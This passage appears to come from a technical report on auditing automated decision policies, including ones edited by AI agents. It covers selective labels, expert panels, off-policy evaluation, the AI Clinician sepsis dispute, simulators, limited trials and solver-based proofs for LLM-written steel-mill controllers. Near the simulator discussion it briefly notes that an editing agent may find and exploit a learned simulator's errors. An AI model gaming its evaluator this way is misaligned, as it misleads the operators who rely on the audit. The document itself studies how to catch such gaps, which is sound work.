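Narrowing the range requires an assumption, usually that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with the same details on file. This is wrong if a loan officer refused people because of something in the interview that was never recorded in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial results for cases where the decision-maker had unrecorded information. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded facts account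 for the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision. A strict automatic cut-off violates the second assumption, because no one below it ever got a loan.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using differences between decision-makers to address this problem. If cases reach judges at random and one judge releases 90% of defendants, that judge's records contain outcomes for many people whom stricter judges would have detained. From the defendants this judge released, an evaluator can remove those the algorithm rates as riskiest until the release rate falls to, say, 80%, then count the failures among the rest. The method cannot assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also cannot be used if a single automatic policy made every past decision, which is likely to be common among operators who now use agents to edit such a policy.

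The auditor can also treat consistent expert decisions as evidence about the missing outcomes, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) did in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. If every experienced lender refuses a certain kind of applicant, it may be because such applicants don't repay. But the lenders may also share a prejudice, and the auditor would then mistake that prejudice for evidence about repayment.

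Ignoring the missing outcomes of refused cases can make a policy steadily worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a developer refits a model to accepted cases only. All the accepted cases are successes, so the best fit is the most extreme setting allowed, and the data never include refused cases that could show it is wrong. An evaluator that scored an agent's edits on accepted cases alone could push the policy in the same direction.

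Models that perform almost equally well on patients with known outcomes can make very different predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment, or another fatal event had intervened. Two models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the patients with unknown outcomes, one model's predictions differed from experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by 5 points.

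The closer model matched the experts partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including people who did recover. Its probabilities for the patients with known outcomes were therefore much less accurate than the other model's, but an auditor who checked only the rankings would have called the two models equivalent.

### Asking experts to decide now

If nobody recorded expert decisions at the time, the auditor can ask a panel of experts for some now. The panel should see cases drawn from the new policy's test runs, ideally with the weighting described above, and each expert should decide alone, without seeing the policy's answer. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, warn that asking experts whether a policy's decisions look reasonable is hard to standardise and open to confirmation bias.

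The expert estimates that Shen and colleagues used came from an unusually thorough panel. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues recruited 38 specialists to review 1,431 patients whose outcomes could not be known. Groups of three or four discussed each case file on a video call and could ask for more details. Each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours, or roughly 40 minutes of expert time per patient.

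Elmer and colleagues also checked the panel in two ways that an auditor could copy. They showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, and the median difference between the two answers was zero on a seven-step scale. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. For these patients, the typical answer was the most optimistic category, and nobody put the chance of recovery below the 25–50% band. So the experts were consistent and could recognise clear recoveries, but neither check shows whether they were right about the doubtful cases, which made up most of the work. The experts also knew that the patients in those cases had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

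A raw agreement rate can flatter a panel. If two experts each approve 80% of applications at random, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 84% observed agreement and 68% expected by chance, κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the direction of 40 policy effects. Their kappa was only 0.32, and each person got 63% to 65% right. The economist, who claimed the most familiarity with the subject, got one more case right than each of the other two. Three people are too few to prove much, but an auditor shouldn't assume a panel is accurate just because of its credentials.

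Elmer and colleagues' study treated a 1% chance of recovery as a clinically important threshold. In 47.9% of cases, some experts put the chance below 1% and others put it at 1% or higher. A policy that used the same threshold could be checked against a unanimous panel in only about half the cases.

The right conclusion to draw from a split among experts depends on its cause. If the file leaves out something important, the experts need more information before they answer again. If they read a written rule differently, the owner of the rule has to settle its meaning. If they understand the case and would still act differently, it is fair to conclude that more than one action is acceptable. A majority vote hides the cause of the split. An average can be worse, because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, it may be meaningless when the experts start from fundamentally different views.

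The audit is more informative if it reports the policy's errors on unanimous cases separately and counts a split case as a fault only when the policy's action lies outside the range of expert answers. The auditor can also compare how often the policy agrees with each expert to how often the experts agree with one another. If the experts agree with one another on 75% of cases and the policy agrees with each of them on 74%, it behaves about as much like them as they do like each other.

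Even a good panel judges one state at a time, so revenue managers who would have made the same decisions as the benchmark might have rejected the hotel table that the language model edited, even though its revenue was good.

### Estimates of what an untried action would have led to

Experts can also estimate an outcome instead of choosing an action. A clinician might look at a patient who received drug A and estimate what drug B would have done. An auditor can combine these estimates, called counterfactual annotations, with the real records to help predict the new policy's average result. This prediction is called off-policy evaluation.

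The obvious method, adding the estimates to the data as if they were extra patients, gives wrong answers even when every estimate is perfect. Tang and Wiens show this with two equally common kinds of patient. Whatever the treatment, one kind has an outcome of 1 and the other has an outcome of 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. The data contain one patient of each kind. An expert correctly estimates that the patient with outcome 1 would also have had an outcome of 1 on the other treatment. If the evaluator adds that estimate as a third patient, two of the three records have an outcome of 1, and the estimated value of a new policy can rise to 2/3.

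Their remedy is to let each real case count once and to divide its weight between the real outcome and the estimates. In the simplest version, with one decision per case and an estimate for every untried action, the value for a case is

π(a|s) r + Σ π(a′|s) g(a′),

where r is the real outcome of the action taken, g(a′) is the estimate for an untried action a′, and π is the new policy's probability of choosing each action.

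Tang and Wiens tested a version for longer sequences of decisions in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Without annotations, the typical error was 0.113, on outcomes between −1 and 1. Adding perfect annotations naively raised it to 0.128, while adding them with the weighted method cut it to 0.013. Even high levels of random noise in the annotations did little harm, but a systematic mistake mattered more. When the annotations described what would happen if the old policy, rather than the new one, took over after the untried action, the typical error was 0.070, and a correction reduced it to 0.028.

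That systematic error is realistic, because clinicians know what usually happens under current practice, not under a policy that no one has used. The amount of work is also a problem, since a complete set for 1,000 hotel episodes of 30 days with seven possible prices would need 6 × 30 × 1,000 = 180,000 estimates. Tang and Wiens simulated all their annotations and involved no human experts.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to use annotations that may be wrong, for policies that make a single decision per case. The safest method uses annotations only to train a model that predicts outcomes. Real outcomes then correct the model's predictions, with weights that account for how often each policy chooses each action. If bad annotations make the predictions 10 points too high, the correction lowers the estimate by 10 points on average. In simulations, biased annotations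 did more damage than noisy ones, and this method was the most robust to both. On hospital records of potassium treatment, with 100 annotations from OpenAI's o1 model, it also had the lowest error, while a method that treated the annotations like real outcomes had the highest.

The guarantee holds only if the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one takes in the same state. Without real outcomes for an action, nothing can correct a bad estimate. The hotel's old table always set the same price in a given state, so it never set the new price at any of the 600 changed entries. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold at those entries, which is where the annotations would be most useful.

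The latest successor has the same condition. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which annotations are worth buying when experts are expensive and language models are cheap but less reliable. Taking one action in isolation, a first annotation does not make the estimate worse if

ε² ≤ (1 − p) [σ²(n + 1)/n − Δ].

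Here ε is the source's average error, p is how often the old policy chose the action, σ² is the variance of real outcomes, n is the number of real outcomes on file, and Δ is the extra variance of the annotations. With n = 4, σ² = 1 and Δ = 0.25, the term in brackets equals 1. If the old policy chose the action 20% of the time, the source's average error can be as high as 0.89. If it chose the action 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.32.

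Xiang and colleagues' method reduced the mean squared error by 20.6% in a simulated clinical task and by 10.8% in an education task with annotations from a language model, compared with using no annotations. These gains are useful but small. Limaye (2025), in *APRIL*, also found that annotations from language models usually helped only up to a point. Xiang and colleagues' method needs a pilot study to estimate each source's average error, and an action that nobody has tried has no real outcome to measure that error against.

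### Written rules with more than one reading

An auditor can check the policy's actions against the operator's written rules, which many operators have even if they have no log. This works only where a rule gives one answer. If one of the tourism company's pricing documents is ambiguous, for example, the language model has to pick a reading, and the condition tree does not show that it made a choice.

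In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for such ambiguities in the airline and retail rules of τ²-bench, a public test for customer-service agents. One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets any customer pay for a better cabin. The rules don't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Cao found 17 such gaps: situations the rules didn't mention, borderline cases they missed, contradictions between rules, undefined terms, and rules that were clear alone but unclear in combination.

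Cao found all 17 by reading the rules before looking at any agent's behaviour, so this check takes little effort and can be done first. In a second stage, Cao examined failed tasks to judge whether a competent employee could have defended the agent's action. Seven of the 50 airline tasks were affected. Three language models succeeded in 37% of their attempts at those tasks and 51% at the others. Seven tasks is a small sample, and they may have been harder for other reasons. But the strongest model's success rate dropped far more on them than the other two models' rates did, which would be odd if difficulty were the only cause.

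The retail rules had two gaps, but neither affected any task because the software blocked the disputed actions. An auditor can therefore give priority to ambiguities where the surrounding system would not block such actions. The fix for an ambiguity belongs in the rule itself. When the benchmark's maintainers revised individual tasks instead, they allowed the upgrade-then-change manoeuvre in one task and forbade it in another under the same rule.

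### Checks that need no right answer

An auditor may not know the correct credit limit for an applicant but can still require that a higher income alone never lower it. To test this, the auditor takes a case, raises the income, changes nothing else, and compares the two limits. If the limit falls from $5,000 to $4,000, at least one of them is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Auditors can also use it to check that an applicant's name makes no difference, or that the order in which applications arrive doesn't affect the result in cases where it shouldn't.

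When the policy is a table, such a check can cover every entry. For example, a hotel might require that, on the same day and in the same market, the price must not fall when fewer rooms are left. With 30 divisions of time, 30 of inventory and 10 of the market, this takes 30 × 10 × 29 = 8,700 comparisons between neighbouring entries, which a computer can make almost instantly. When the policy is a trained model, the auditor has to sample pairs of cases unless a proof can cover all of them.

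The requirement can be wrong. A part-time student who reports an income of $400,000 should perhaps get a query instead of a higher limit. Changing one field can also create an impossible applicant, such as one whose income has doubled but whose tax paid has not changed. People who know the business should agree on the exceptions before the test, or each failure will be easy to explain away.

Passing is weak evidence on its own, because a consistent policy can still be bad. The hotel's original table, with $120 in every entry, passes all 8,700 comparisons.

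## How well can old records, simulation and limited trials predict a new policy's results?

To predict how much revenue a new price table will earn or how many patients a new dosing rule will save, an auditor can reweight records made under the old policy, run the new policy in a simulator, or try it on a limited number of real cases. Consistency checks and expert opinions don't provide these figures. All three prediction methods depend on coverage, the extent to which the evidence includes the states the new policy will reach and the actions it will take there.

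### Reweighting old records

Most off-policy evaluation starts from importance weighting. The evaluator gives extra weight to recorded cases in which the old policy happened to take an action that the new one favours. For policies that make one decision per case, the estimate of the new policy's average result is

V = (1/N) Σ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ|sᵢ).

N is the number of cases and rᵢ is the result of case i. The weight wᵢ is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, divided by the old policy's.

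Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions in 1,000 cases, taking A 90% of the time and B 10%. The new policy always chooses B. Each of the 900 cases with A gets a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, and each of the 100 cases with B gets 1/0.1 = 10. If 80 of those 100 succeeded, the estimate is 10 × 80/1,000 = 0.8, which is the success rate among the B cases. Because only those 100 cases count, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,000 usable cases, it would have been 2.5 points.

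Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, measure this loss with a mismatch score:

Ψ = Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a).

Here d(s,a) is the share of the new policy's decisions that involve state s and action a, and q(s,a) is the share of the records that do. The score is 1 when the two shares match everywhere. Li and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's squared error that is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of records. In the example, B makes up all of the new policy's decisions and 10% of the records, so Ψ = 1²/0.1 = 10 and the 1,000 records count as about 1,000/10 = 100 cases. If the old policy had never chosen B, the auditor would have to divide by zero. A million more records of that kind wouldn't help, because none would show what happens after B.

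When an episode contains many decisions, the traditional weight is the product of the ratios for every decision, and coverage shrinks quickly as decisions are added. Suppose a hotel used to vary its prices at random, and each day had a 90% chance of charging the price in the new table. Over 30 days, only about 4% of episodes would match the table every day (0.9³⁰), so about 42 of 1,000 would be usable. With a 50% chance per day, about one episode in a billion would match. Li and colleagues avoid the product by weighting each combination of state and action separately, but must then estimate how often the new policy would reach each state.

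Many automated policies always take the same action in a given state. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) examines what can still be learned from the records of such policies. Its data came from Mercari, an online marketplace that uses a fixed rule to decide which customers receive a coupon. Customers just inside and just outside the rule's boundary are nearly alike, so comparing them shows the coupon's effect. Narita and colleagues predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the extra coupons cost. For this prediction, they had to assume that the coupon has the same average effect on all kinds of customer. Without that assumption, the estimate holds only near the boundary. That may be enough for an edit that moves a cut-off slightly, but an agent that rewrites the whole rule will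 change decisions far from the boundary.

### The AI Clinician dispute

The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (October 2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system that had learned from intensive-care records how to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. They reported that its choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the clinicians'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the system's.

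Komorowski and two of his co-authors had already helped to show how both kinds of evidence can mislead, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, May 2018). That paper evaluated its own sepsis policy on similar records. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had received treatment that matched the policy throughout, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of the usual 13. One estimator gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone, because that estimate counted only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

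Matching doses were poor evidence for the policy too. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, mortality was lowest when the doses patients received matched the learned policy's, but the same was true for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Much of this pattern arises because the sickest patients receive the largest doses. The learned policy was also unstable. When the researchers re-sorted patients into 100 states from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

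In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (February 2019) pointed to a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results, in which a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They also rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below target for hours while their version recommended no treatment. They argued that importance weighting ignores cases in which the system departs from the doctors, so a policy could score well by acting differently from them on the patients most likely to die.

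In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that Jeter and colleagues had built a different system. The rebuilt version was trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and it used one-hour steps. The objection is fair, and a single patient proves little about either system. They also explained that the no-drug policy scored well because its estimate used only the healthiest patients, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended an action that more than 5% of doctors had taken.

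That last figure doesn't establish good coverage, because the records averaged about 14 decisions per patient. Even if doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the system at each decision, independently each time, only one 14-decision stay in 16,384 would have matched throughout. The records had too few matching stays to show that the system's advice was good, though the critics hadn't shown that it was bad. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called the system "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

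Newer systems stay closer to what doctors do. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes doses that imitate doctors' choices, and a separate model picks among them. The researchers can calculate the exact probability that the policy gives each dose, so the numerator of the weighting ratio no longer has to be estimated. On held-out patients, the policy's estimated value exceeded the doctors' by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The denominator remains a problem. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* pointed out in 2022 that nobody knows the exact probabilities behind human decisions.

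The evidence for Pei and colleagues' policy also comes entirely from past records. In August 2026, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* still described clinical use of such systems as "far from reality" and gave the evaluation methods as the reason. A review of sepsis tools, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends treating most of their output as hypotheses to test on new patients, which seems right.

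### Testing the simulator

A simulator lets the auditor run the new policy in a closed loop, but somebody has to check that it behaves like the real environment, usually by testing whether it reproduces past results. Komorowski and colleagues' simulator predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the real 22.5%, and nearly matched the average length of the records. But they ran the doctors' own policy in this check, so they tested the simulator where it had the most data. The match is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can predict what would happen under the AI Clinician's doses.

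Gottesman and colleagues found that a simulator can also be far too optimistic about a new policy. On their scale, saving every patient would be worth about 50 at the usual length of stay. The policy's simulated value was 70, which would require saving every patient and also cutting the average stay from 13 intervals to fewer than six. Comparing a simulated result with the best achievable result takes a few minutes and can expose this kind of error.

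A stronger test is to predict the results of actions or policies that were not used to build the simulator. For example, a hotel could raise its price by $20 on some randomly chosen days and compare the change in bookings with the simulator's prediction. If the hotel has used several policies, it could also build the simulator without the records from one of them, then compare the simulator's predictions with that policy's results.

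Even a careful simulator must produce outcomes for actions that almost nobody has tried. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines this problem in ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator based on hospital records. It has 17,825 combinations of state and action, but the records cover only 2,238 of them well enough to estimate what happens next. By default, the simulator treats any other action as the average of the well-covered actions in the same state. A policy of random doses then saves 78.0% of patients, almost the same as the doctors' 78.2%. If the simulator instead treats every poorly covered action as fatal, the random policy saves 0.8% and the doctors 41.6%.

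Neither assumption is realistic, but Alif and colleagues use them to set limits on a policy's true results. Assuming that every poorly covered action is fatal gives the lower limit. The averaging rule gives an upper limit if poorly covered actions have no hidden benefit over the usual ones. One policy is better than another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. Among pairs of policies where poorly covered actions mattered, 46.3% could be ranked this way if the assumption about hidden benefits held, but only 6.6% could be ranked without it.

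Alif and colleagues also tried the method on a different sepsis simulator, whose exact behaviour they knew. None of the 152,237 comparisons that passed was wrong. When they instead estimated the simulator's behaviour from a limited number of records, as a real auditor would have to, about one in ten was wrong.

Their work suggests that every auditor could ask for the chance that an episode includes at least one poorly covered action. For one learned policy it was 13.3%, so different assumptions about those actions could change its estimated survival rate by at most 13.3 percentage points. For the doctors it was 47.6%, because they also sometimes take unusual actions.

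Researchers have also begun to build simulators for language-model agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "world model" trained on records of one agent's work, such as shopping on a website. A new agent then acts inside the model, which generates the environment's responses. In six comparisons, the model's ranking of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with their real ranking, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for the best older method.

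These comparisons were fairly easy, however. Most involved only five policies, made by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one agent's actions with random ones. An auditor usually has to distinguish a good policy from a slightly different one. Liu and colleagues also tested how well their model ranked policies, not how accurately it predicted their scores, so an auditor could use it to help choose which candidates to try for real but not to tell whether any of them would lose money. They suggest roughly this use, with a small budget of real trials for the best or closest candidates. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a learned simulator can amplify bias if it is wrong, and an editing agent may find and exploit its errors.

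### Choosing a limited number of trials

Real trials can fill the gaps in old records, and Li and colleagues' method helps the auditor decide which ones to run. If trials make up a share α of all the evidence, the combined coverage is

q = (1 − α) q_old + α q_trials.

The auditor looks for the trials that minimize the mismatch score Ψ. In the earlier example, adding 250 trials of B brings the cases with B to 350 out of 1,250, or 28%. The mismatch falls from 10 to 1/0.28, or about 3.6, so the evidence is now equivalent to about 350 cases (1,250/3.6). The margin of error falls from 8 percentage points to about 4.

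The choice is harder when the new policy has thousands of states, since the auditor can't simply put the environment into a chosen state. To learn what happens with five rooms left a month before the stay, a hotel first has to sell the other rooms. The method therefore allows only plans in which the visits to each state equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states. It produces a trial policy, which may differ from both the old policy and the new one. The trial policy tends to lead to situations that occur often under the new policy but rarely in the records.

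At the start, the auditor has only rough estimates of how the environment responds and where the new policy will lead. Li and colleagues therefore run the trials in three rounds. After each round they add the results to the records, update both estimates and calculate a new trial policy.

They compared these designed trials with random ones and with running the new policy. The table shows the typical error (the root-mean-square error) in the estimate of the new policy's value.

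| Test | Old records + trials | Records alone | With random trials | With trials of the new policy | With designed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 + 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 + 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 + 20 | 10.99 | 11.55 | 9.54 | 5.66 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 + 200 | 10.99 | 13.59 | 7.45 | 4.87 |
| Waymo scenes | 1,000 + 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
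| Waymo scenes | 1,000 + 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Waymo scenes | 500 + 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Gridworld is a maze of 15 squares. The old policy mostly wandered on the left, while the new one heads for a goal on the right. When Li and colleagues estimated the new policy's value from records alone, the error was about as large as the true value, 3.02. Five designed trials reduced the error to about a tenth of that value.

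In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently. The new policy is a trained pilot with a planted fault that makes it fire a side engine 20% of the time near the ground. The policy's true value is about 14, so even the error of 4.87 after 200 designed trials is large.

Li and colleagues ran every trial of the driving test in a simulator, using traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The old policy copied the human drivers in the recordings, and the score was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. With 50 trials, the designed trials had half the error of the next-best method. At 200 trials the advantage had almost gone, and with only 500 old records, running the new policy did slightly better. The method is most useful when an operator can run only a few trials, since with hundreds it may do nearly as well by running the new policy.

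The method also assumes that the auditor knows the new policy's probability of choosing each action in each state. This is easy when the policy is a table or program written by an editing agent, because the auditor can run it. The method also needs measured results, which are harder to get in lending, where months may pass before anyone defaults. Finally, it requires permission to run the trials, which use policies chosen for the information they yield rather than for good results. A hotel might accept a few badly priced nights, but a hospital could hardly choose patients' doses this way.

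### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new policy receives live cases and records what it would do, while a person or the old policy still makes the decisions. Researchers tested the AI Clinician this way after the dispute. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, an entry in a British health research register, describes a "passive evaluation" of the system in an operational environment. For a follow-up pilot in two London hospital trusts, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants in two groups, senior intensive-care doctors and patients with sepsis. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, the doctors say whether each suggested dose seems appropriate and whether they would intervene if the patient were about to receive it automatically. The second question is especially useful because it concerns the situation that deployment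 would create.

A shadow run can reveal missing fields, late data, crashes and strange recommendations without risk. But it doesn't show the results of the new policy's actions, and it tests the policy only in states that the old policy's decisions produced. The hotel table edited by the language model would have looked very poor in a shadow run beside the benchmark because the two often disagreed on the price, even though they earned nearly the same revenue.

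A staged release applies the new policy to a small share of real cases and increases the share if the results stay within set limits. A chain of 200 hotels might start with ten chosen at random. It should assign whole hotels rather than individual bookings, because bookings at the same hotel compete for the same rooms, so a cheap sale under one policy affects what can be sold under the other. Random assignment also improves coverage, since the chain then has comparable records of both policies.

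A small stage will reveal only large problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, the operator needs roughly 1,100 independent cases under each policy. Problems can also go unnoticed when outcomes are slow. If a lender expands the release every week and borrowers take six months to default, the policy may have approved thousands of bad loans before the first default. The lender should either wait for outcomes before expanding or use an earlier sign, such as a missed first payment.

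Rollback means restoring the old policy if the new one goes wrong. The operator should decide in advance which results will trigger it and who can order it, and should practise the switch. Even a fast rollback doesn't undo decisions already made, such as rooms sold too cheaply or applicants turned away. The old policy also has to work in the conditions the new one leaves behind. If a hotel sold most of its rooms two months early under the new pricing table, it will have to price the rest using the old table, in conditions where that table may never have been used.

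### What zero failures can show

A few hundred cases may be enough to estimate an average, but measuring rare failures takes far more. Suppose a policy causes a serious failure with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 5,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.06%.

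That is more than good enough when a failure means a slightly mispriced room. But a treatment policy that makes a million decisions a year could pass the same test and still cause up to 600 serious failures a year. The auditor would need three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. Reweighted records give much weaker limits, about 3% from the 100 usable cases in the earlier example and about 0.9% from the 350 cases after the extra trials. Li and colleagues designed their trials to estimate average results, and they leave the worst outcomes to future work.

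Trials are often less independent than they look. In the hotel simulator, 5,000 daily prices come from only about 167 episodes, and what happens on one day affects the next. If the auditor counts episodes instead of prices, the limit rises to 1.8% per episode. Every simulated episode also shares the simulator's errors, so the rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulated hotel, not in the real one.

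The auditor can learn more from the same number of simulated trials by starting them in dangerous states. Suppose serious failures can happen only in one such state, and one episode in 1,000 reaches it. After 3,000 trials from that state without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for episodes that reach it and one in a million for episodes in general. But the auditor can't confirm from these trials that failures happen only in that state, or that only one episode in 1,000 reaches it.

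## What can be proved about a policy before it runs?

A proof can establish that a policy obeys a precisely stated rule on every input in a given range, including untested ones. After 5,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%. A proof lowers that limit to zero if the rule is right and the proof tool works. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had trouble with both conditions when they audited 174 controllers that a language model had written for a simulated steel mill.

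### How a solver covers every input

A specification is a precise statement of a property that the policy must have. To prove that the policy meets it, the auditor translates the policy into formulas and adds the negation of the specification as a further constraint. The auditor then runs an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or establishes that there are none. Any values it finds form a counterexample, an input on which the policy violates the specification. If there are none, the policy meets the specification on every input.

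Suppose a hotel's pricing program starts at $140, adds $40 when fewer than ten rooms are left, and subtracts $60 in the last three days before the stay. The specification is that the price never falls below $100. The solver searches for a counterexample and finds that with ten rooms left and two days to go, the price is $80. If the hotel cuts the late discount to $40, the four possible combinations of conditions give $140, $180, $100 and $140, so no counterexample exists. Because the solver works with the conditions instead of trying inputs one by one, it can also handle inputs such as temperature, which have no finite list of values.

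Random tests would find the $80 price quickly, since it applies to many states in the last three days. They are much more likely to miss a fault that affects only a narrow range of inputs.

How much a solver can prove depends on the form of the policy. A table hardly needs a solver, because an ordinary program can check every entry. Rules that only compare and combine a few attributes are easy to translate for the solver. General-purpose programs are harder to translate because they contain loops, lists and calls to other code that the translator may be unable to follow. Restricted languages such as Vulcan's reduce this difficulty. In many neural networks, each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so a large network can have too many to check. Siboni and colleagues' proof method doesn't apply to neural policies.

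### Proofs for 174 steel-rolling controllers

In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a heated slab between rollers several times until it reaches the target thickness. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, wrote the controllers as short Python programs and revised them after seeing their results on eight simulated jobs. On a wider set of 81 similar jobs, the best controller averaged 60.9 points, compared with 46.7 for a simple baseline written by hand.

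The audit had five layers:

1. Static checks looked for unsafe or malformed code without running it.
2. Interval analysis calculated the range of values that each output could take.
3. A list of 11 specifications set out what a controller should do.
4. Z3, an SMT solver, tried to prove the specifications.
5. Tests on 207 inputs, 200 of them random, covered what Z3 could not prove.

The whole audit took about 0.05 seconds per controller. The table shows the results for each specification.

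| Required property | Controllers for which Z3 proved it | Controllers that failed it in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never thins the slab below the target | 174 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit per pass | 174 | 0 |
| Never requests a negative reduction | 174 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 13 |
| Smaller grain in the steel, longer wait | 98 | 0 |
| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 0 |
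| Reduction responds to thickness | Tests only | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain | Tests only | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | Tests only | 92 |
| Same input, same output | Tests only | 0 |
| Small input change, no sudden jump in output | Tests only | 2 |

Z3 also found counterexamples to the speed rule for two controllers. The audit counted only breaches of the most important properties as errors, so all 174 controllers passed.

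The first three rows, the safety properties, owe more to the simulator than to the controllers. Before each pass, the simulator supplies a mask, a list of the reductions that the controller may choose. The largest one allowed is at most

min(L, 0.7h, h − t),

where L is the mill's limit per pass, h is the slab's current thickness and t is the target. Any reduction on the list therefore satisfies all three safety properties, however the controller arrived at it. The simulator also enforces the mask, much as Borg rules out unsuitable machines before AlphaEvolve's function ranks them. This is a sensible way to prevent damage, but it means that the proofs reveal very little about the quality of each controller. They also assume that the program doesn't crash, which only the tests examined.

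### The rule that nobody wrote

Siboni and colleagues then tried the controllers on 42 unfamiliar jobs, with thinner targets, thicker slabs and other changes. The best controller, which had passed every safety specification, stalled on five, while the simple baseline failed to finish two.

One of the five jobs was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, 3.400015 mm remained to be removed. The controller has a finishing rule that removes all the remaining thickness at once if the mask allows it. The mask works in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest reduction it allowed was 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too small for the rule to apply. Siboni and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer stores most decimals only approximately.

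The controller therefore skipped its finishing rule and used its formula for gentle rolling, h(1 − e^−0.1), which gave a reduction of about 0.5 mm. But the simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

None of the 11 specifications required progress. The missing one-line rule is that if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the reduction must be at least 1 mm.

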